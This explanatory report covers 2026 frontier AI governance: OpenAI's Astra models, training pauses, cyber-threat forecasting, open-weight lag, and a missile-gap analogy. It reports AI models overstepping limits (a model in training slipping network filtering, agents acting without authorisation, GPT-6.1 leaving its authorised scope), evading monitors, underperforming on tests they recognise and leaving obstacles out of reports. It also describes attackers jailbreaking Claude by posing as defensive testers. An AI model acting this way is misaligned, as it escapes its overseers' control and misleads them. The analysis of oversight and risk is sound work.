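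Another forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that Astra improved most on tests that resemble the July incident. The difference was smaller in simulated office work, where harmful outcomes fell from 8.0% to 3.0% under the default settings. The post argues that OpenAI is fixing the failures it knows about one by one, and that the pattern is hard to explain otherwise. A simpler explanation is that a model can recognise an attack on a forbidden server more readily than an email it should have checked with the user first. The post is also wrong that minor flags were almost equally common, since Astra had about 30% fewer.

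Transformer, a news site on AI policy, raised the related worry that Astra might be pretending to be well behaved to pass the tests. The existing tests can't rule this out. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's warnings to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings. They were in the system card, but a customer who read only the announcement would have seen the 0% and not AISI's 60 out of 499.

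### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI model in training got through a gap in the network filtering. The model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, and it consulted an outside chatbot, which was not part of its task. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. An automatic stop that staff expected to work had not worked, which caused confusion.

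The harm seems to have been slight, and the model did not identify the person. But the incident happened less than a month after OpenAI judged its new controls good enough to restart large training runs. The monitoring worked as intended, so more sensitive monitors would not have solved the problem. OpenAI needed a stop mechanism that worked, and it had apparently not tested its existing one under realistic conditions.

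OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It also barred live internet access during training, then resumed training on 1 October. This was a good use of a pause, because a successful escape would have been a clear reason to wait longer.

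Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

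In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI stopping a release because of an estimate of behaviour. The company gave up a finished product and an announced plan, which organisations that escalate their commitments rarely do. But it kept selling the original Astra, although AISI had just reported that Astra also went out of bounds. GPT-6.1 may have been considerably worse, or OpenAI may have thought that withdrawing a product would be more disruptive than delaying one. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI does not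 appear to have published a comparison of the two models or a numerical threshold for release.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and a test that didn't last

The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November with the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI again rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. It was also the company's first publicly released model to reach High for self-improvement, which concerns how much a model can speed up AI research. On most tests of behaviour it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading some monitors.

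In September OpenAI wrote that if later models became harder to monitor at a similar rate, it would probably soon be much less confident in detecting misbehaviour. It did not say how much harder monitoring would have to become before it would stop, and nothing obliged it to wait when the next release was harder to monitor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, argues that OpenAI has no apparent plan to reverse the trend. It also suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores may be unimpressive because the model underperformed in tests it recognised. This second point is speculative, but it is hard to dismiss given OpenAI's own finding about hidden underperformance.

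Capability had meanwhile exceeded another estimate. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, citing the Guardian, says that AISI's chief executive had expected the simulation to remain unsolved for at least a few months. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

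A set-up error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and the network had no staff watching for intruders. The result therefore doesn't show that either model could get into such a network from outside or go unnoticed. It also doesn't show how often they would attack a network without being asked, because they were told to attack this one.

### Who could have said no

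OpenAI's process was strongest where it had set a trigger in advance. The company had defined Critical before it tested Astra, and it announced its doubt within a day of forming it, although this meant stopping some of its own work. It had no comparable public threshold for behaviour. It introduced tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and GPT-6.1 shows that a bad result can stop a release. But without published limits, nobody outside the company can check whether the standard changed between September and November.

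OpenAI kept the power to stop a stage within the company. For Astra, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decided. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2's system card, says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to the public. The advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI argues that the new requirements slow its releases but let it move forward with more confidence. Two pauses and a shelved model are evidence that it means this, but the leaders who want to release a model still judge whether it is ready.

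Outsiders checked Astra's capability fairly well before release, because Irregular could count working attacks. They had much less time to examine its behaviour. AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors would catch Astra during tasks, and at launch it was still investigating whether Astra attacks only what it believes to be simulated. Waiting for that work would have delayed OpenAI's sales by some weeks. The results could have changed the decision to release, since a model that attacks only fake targets is much safer to release than one that can't tell fake targets from real ones.

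## Forecasting what attackers and rivals can do with AI

OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers, but this protects a bank or hospital only until attackers have an equally capable model without restrictions. A threat forecast estimates when that will happen and how much it will matter. It combines four estimates:

- what the best model can do today
- how long it will take others to get an equal
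- what that equal costs to run
- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do.

The forecast usually relies on the capabilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some attackers will gain similar capabilities sooner by jailbreaking a restricted model or stealing its weights.

### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. On that index, the best open-weight models since January 2026 have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short tasks, and it did about as well as models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model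 nearly seven months older.

Other measurements differ. CAISI (2026), AISI's American counterpart, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind overall, while AISI found that it matched a model only five months older on short cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that lag for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. In AISI's tests, it narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about 3 months in October 2025, 4 in May 2026 and 6 to 7 in October 2026, but the last estimate covers only cyber skills.

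All these figures measure a past lag, the age of the closed model that an open-weight one has just matched. If closed models have recently jumped ahead, as AISI thinks they did in April 2026, open-weight models could take longer than the measured lag to match them.

### When attackers might have Astra's equal

Suppose a bank wants to know when attackers will have an unrestricted model that hacks as well as Astra did at its release on 3 September 2026. The simplest forecast is

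date = release of the best model + lag + time to put the new model to use

Epoch's 4 months and AISI's 4 to 7 months put the equal's arrival between early January and early April 2027. If attackers then need a month to build tools around it, the range becomes early February to early May, with a middle date in mid-March. The bank can then vary one input at a time:

| Input | Range tried | Resulting date |
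|---|---|---|
| Lag | 4 to 7 months | early February to early May 2027 |
| Time to put the model to use | 0 to 3 months | mid-February to mid-May 2027 |
| Extra effort by the attacker | worth 0 to 5 months of progress | mid-October 2026 to mid-March 2027 |

The last row comes from a study by Lyptus Research. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon on hacking tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million. The increase is 1.76 doublings, which equals ten months of progress at the study's doubling time of 5.7 months.

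The table counts only half of that gain. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, notes that the larger budget went to tasks the model had already failed, so some of the gain may come from having another try. Extra tokens also don't help a model that is stuck, and GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's simulated attack. Even so, the attacker's effort changes the date more than any other input. The lag would have a larger effect only if the bank allowed for the most extreme estimates, 3 and 10 months.

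Cost affects who can attack more than it affects when they can. AISI estimates that a long run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fifty runs with GLM-5.2 would cost about $2,300, which might deter a teenager but not a ransomware gang.

We can check the method against an earlier case. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks by itself. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equal would appear between August and November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights after a two-week delay. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that such models "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on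 Chrome's V8 engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and one benchmark doesn't show that the two models are equal. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, although this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In another test, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code, and its memory of code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. That makes the test a poor guide to how well the model finds flaws in unfamiliar software, but the result is less reassuring for anyone who runs software the model remembers. If Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months holds, an equal model would have been due in October or November, which is still within the range.

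### What AI adds to an attacker

A model that writes attack code helps a gang with no skilled engineers more than it helps a spy agency with hundreds. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking whether a new capability changes the balance between attackers and defenders.

The best evidence that AI makes attackers more capable concerns the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its installation by users. An attacker can study the fix to find the flaw, which used to take rare expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from 8 of them without help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also turn Firefox fixes into attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

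These experiments show what a model can produce, but they don't compare attackers who have the model with attackers who don't. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. Defenders can also use the models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively. That is plausible for Firefox, which has a large security team and frequent updates, but less so for a hospital with old equipment.

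#### An espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic said the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the operations, with people stepping in for a few decisions, and that the attacks succeeded in a small number of cases.

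If every part of the work took equal time, automating 80 to 90% of it would let the same staff attack 5 to 10 times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as discoveries, so people had to check its results. The attackers also relied largely on ordinary hacking tools, which suggests that the model added speed and scale more than new skills.

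Security researchers criticised the report for leaving out the technical traces that would let other organisations check the account or look for the same intruders. Some doubted that the attackers could have got so much out of a model that often failed when the researchers used it themselves. Anthropic also corrected its claim about the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its model was powerful and that the company could catch misuse.

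Anthropic's account is good evidence that attackers tried to automate a campaign and had some success, because the company could see how they used its model and had little to gain from inventing a failure of its own safeguards. It is poor evidence for the exact percentage, and it provides hardly any evidence of what the group could have done without AI.

Later evidence has the same limitation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A wave of critical flaws became public in October 2026, and Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) reconsiders his view of the danger. But flaws that defenders disclose and repair also add to such a wave, so the size of the wave doesn't measure how much attackers gained.

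#### A trial in a biology laboratory

Biology has a randomised comparison, which cybersecurity lacks. From June to August 2025, researchers at Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use AI models and half had only the internet. In results published in February 2026, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

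Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial would have missed a true doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, about three times in four. A trial would need about 640 people to have a good chance of detecting it.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

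It constrains a forecast for today's models less. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the 2025 models doubled a novice's chance of completing the core task, and otherwise that they made no difference. The observed counts are about 0.4 times as probable under doubling, so the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.29. If the 2025 models didn't double success, the forecaster gives later models a 0.4 chance of doing so. The probability that today's models double it is then

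0.29 + 0.71 × 0.4 = 0.57

Before the trial, the same calculation gave 0.70. The trial therefore lowers the estimate for today's models by 13 percentage points, compared with 21 for the models it tested.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024. In the trial a year later, novices using models at least that good still mostly failed in the laboratory. A newer model's higher score on written questions is therefore weak evidence that it would help a novice much more. According to the same report, models are increasingly able to give real-time help in the laboratory, which is closer to what the novices needed. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

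### Publishing the weights

People can copy published weights, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. Z.ai acknowledged this loss of control when it announced GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

Because nobody can undo the stage, the developer needs to be much surer before taking it. Suppose a model would bring benefits of 0.2 a month for 24 months and, if it is dangerous, also do harm of 2 a month. If the developer hosts the model, it can notice the harm and withdraw the model after three months. The outcomes are:

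| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Acceptable if the chance of danger is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | +4.8 | −5.4 | 47% |
| Weights published | +4.8 | −43.2 | 10% |

Publishing can bring larger benefits, which would raise the 10%. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model, and no company can take it away from them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests.

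Developers sometimes argue that someone else will soon publish an equal model anyway. In this example, an equal model arriving after six months would reduce the benefit of publishing to 1.2 and the loss to 10.8. The decision would matter less, but publishing would be no easier to justify because the limit would still be 10%.

For an open model, unlike a hosted one, testers also have to measure what it can do without its safeguards and estimate how soon defenders can repair the flaws it can find. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says Z.ai spent its two-week delay on safety tests with vetted security partners. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious problem, but few hospitals could replace vulnerable equipment in that time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk did not cover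 open models, so no outsider had to review the decision to release a model's weights, which is the hardest to correct.

### The missile gap

Forecasts of a rival's strength can cause harm by being too high. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and two months later it launched the satellite Sputnik. Americans began to fear a missile gap, a period in which the Soviet Union would have far more of these missiles than the United States. Official estimates supported them for several years:

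| Date of the US estimate | Soviet long-range missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | could reach 100 by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

Historians now put the number of operational launchers in 1961 at about four.

The early forecasts started from what Soviet factories could build. But the first Soviet missile was cumbersome, so the government deployed very few and waited for a better one. Meanwhile, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. One would expect such boasts from a weak state that gains by looking strong.

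American spy planes had found no large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the country. If the missiles had been at 20 bases scattered at random, photographs of a tenth of the territory would have missed every base 12% of the time, while photographs of half of it would have missed them all about once in a million times. Real bases are not scattered at random, but the calculation shows why satellites, with their wider coverage, could settle an argument that planes could not. The first successful satellite returned its film in August 1960, and a year of satellite pictures led to the low estimate of September 1961.

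By then the build-up was under way. John Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In March 1961 he asked Congress to expand the planned Polaris fleet from 19 submarines to 29 and to double production capacity for Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually built 41 of the submarines and deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

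The false estimate was only one cause. McNamara had told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, yet the requests went ahead, and the programme kept growing after the satellite count. Submarines were a reasonable purchase under either estimate because they could survive a surprise attack. The case for more Minutemen depended more on Soviet numbers, so Kennedy could have delayed that request until the photographs arrived.

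### Decisions that depend on an AI lead

Anthropic now has a policy that depends on an estimate of its rivals. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that if a company pauses without a lead, it may only let a less careful one overtake it.

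Judging by public evidence, Anthropic had no such lead in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

The index can't measure small leads reliably. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 and scored 155.3 and 155.9. The interval around each score is about 11 points wide. Epoch found that open-weight models were 8 points and four months behind, so at that rate 11 points represent more than five months. Two models' scores share some of their error, so the difference between them is somewhat more certain than either score. Even so, a company two months ahead could honestly say it wasn't sure it had a lead.

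That uncertainty has opposite effects under Anthropic's two rules. The company adds safeguards when it can't rule out that a model is dangerous, but it may continue when it can't establish that it has a significant lead. A company that overestimates its rivals will skip pauses that its lead would have allowed, much as the United States bought missiles it didn't need. Anthropic could reduce this risk by stating how many months count as significant and letting someone outside the company estimate its lead.

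Governments have similar difficulties estimating a foreign rival's strength. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Pukar Hamal, who runs a security company, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and data it would need to compete. But Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month after Kimi K3 came out, so a government that had relaxed after the assessment would soon have had to revise its estimate.

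The comparison with the missile gap fails in several ways. Anyone can test a rival's published model, so the evidence on released systems is much better than anything the Americans had in 1958. But satellites can't count unreleased models, and a rival can copy software or train on another model's answers far faster than it can build missile bases. An AI lead may therefore disappear before anyone has measured it. Overestimating a rival also has different effects, because the extra missiles were mainly a response to a danger from abroad, while a developer that skips a pause keeps building the system whose dangers were the reason to consider pausing.
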